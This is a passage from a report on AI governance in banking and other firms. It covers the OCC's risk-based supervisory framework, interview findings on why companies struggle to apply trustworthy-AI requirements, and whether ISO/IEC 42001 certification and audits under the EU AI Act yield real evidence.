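In that framework, the OCC suggests banks could classify a system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of nine factors a bank might consider.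 The others include whether the bank can reverse a decision and how the system affects customers. Considering customers partly corrects the April guidance's focus on the bank's own losses.

The agent teams that Pan and colleagues studied already worked in much the same way. The OCC also suggests monitoring rare failures that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their reliability average because of such failures. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no new obligations for banks.

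### Why companies find the frameworks hard to apply

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain about the expert group's seven requirements and about standards and laws. The researchers recruited them through their own networks. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, three in data analytics, and the rest in jobs such as marketing, customer support and product design. None was a machine-learning engineer, so the interviews show how frameworks look to people who have to apply them across a company rather than to those who build the models.

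| Difficulty | Participants who raised it (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Companies rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
| Models are hard to explain | 13 |
| Standards specific to trustworthy AI are lacking | 11 |
| Compliance relies too much on good faith and assumptions | 11 |
| Responsibilities are unclear | 10 |
| Companies have to take suppliers' compliance on trust | 10 |
| Tools for assessing AI are lacking | 8 |
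| The effects of the AI Act are confusing | 5 |

Small differences between these counts mean nothing, because there were only 15 participants, all chosen through contacts. Still, two thirds of them mentioned unclear responsibilities, while only a third mentioned confusion about the AI Act. The postponement gives companies more time to understand the law, but they will still have to decide which department must keep the records. Participants said departments tended to see compliance as paperwork that distracted from their real goals, and to think another department should do it. A few companies had set up committees with members from several departments.

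Participants also disagreed about who outside the company was responsible. Three held the provider accountable for the whole system, wherever its data and parts came from. Others thought responsibility was blurred when several companies had contributed. The AI Act places the main responsibility on the provider that builds or modifies a system and puts it on the market, but McCormack and colleagues found that companies had not yet understood this. The confusion is understandable, because a bank that buys a model and substantially changes it may become a provider itself, with duties it had expected the supplier to fulfil.

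Six participants described a conflict between fairness and profit, and six said that their companies lacked systematic tests for bias. A senior data analyst said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts show senior leaders several sets of features, some more biased and some less profitable, and the leaders choose mainly by their financial targets. Such a company could follow many of a framework's procedures, carefully measuring bias, documenting it and discussing it at the highest level, and still choose the less fair model.

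Two participants said that transparency led senior leaders to trust AI systems more and accept their results sooner. At one company, staff used SHAP and LIME to explain models to management. Another company explained its models internally but not to its users. Bhatt and colleagues likewise found in 2019 that explanations rarely left the organisation.

Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and policies, but that these are seldom tailored to a specific product, industry or stage of development. For example, a requirement to be "robust" means different things to a team whose agent answers customers and a team that classifies satellite images. Deng and colleagues want regulators to favour rules that companies can carry out and that hold them accountable for results, rather than rules about procedure. They also point out that companies build expertise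 when they expect regulation, so the EU's postponement could slow that work even though it allows more time for it.

### Does certification produce evidence or paperwork?

Certification can help buyers who cannot check suppliers themselves. A hospital, for example, lacks the time and access to inspect every supplier's data, tests and staff. Ten of the participants in the Irish and British study said that companies had to take suppliers' compliance on blind faith. A certifier can examine the evidence once on behalf of many buyers. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord note that a certification label can also summarize an audit in terms that end users understand.

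According to research cited by McCormack and colleagues, banks that used ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard for managing information security, managed risks and responded to incidents better, and their staff culture was more aware of security. ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach to AI, so companies that use it might see similar benefits.

Experience with the same standard also gives reasons to doubt certification. Participants told McCormack and colleagues that bonuses could depend on obtaining certificates, which gave employees a reason to do the minimum or even lie. Auditors sometimes discussed their findings with a company before writing the official report, so the company could respond before anything was on record. Audits focused more on whether documents existed than on whether they were good. McCormack and colleagues also cite a study in which pressure to keep ISO/IEC 27001 certification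 led some employees to bypass security measures.

Only two of the 15 participants, both in IT or cybersecurity, said that auditors face financial pressure to approve companies, and they were describing security audits, not AI audits. Still, an auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company being audited pays them and can replace them.

Changing who pays auditors can make their audits more reliable. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Nobody has shown that the same arrangement would work for AI, where auditors have no instrument as straightforward as a pollution meter.

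Much of the disagreement depends on what a certificate covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company manages its AI work systematically, for example by having a procedure for assessing harm to different groups. It does not establish that any particular loan model is accurate or fair. A certificate for the model could state that a named version found at least 80% of defaults among both salaried and self-employed applicants in last year's records. A bank could check that claim against its own data.

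Two participants wanted certificates with results of this kind, and three thought ISO standards were no longer enough without real-time technical assessment. Continuous checks would suit language models, since a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. But a certificate based only on numbers would miss some harms. McCormack and colleagues criticise most of their participants for reducing fairness to measurable bias and overlooking harm from their own decisions about what to build and how to use it. For example, a certifier could confirm that a model treats men and women equally without considering whether the company should be scoring them at all.

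The AI Act relies on European standards to describe in detail how providers can comply, and the standards committee was still working on them in July 2026. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace compliance with the Act. For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance. From December 2027, a bank may therefore buy a loan model whose formal declaration of conformity no outside auditor has checked.
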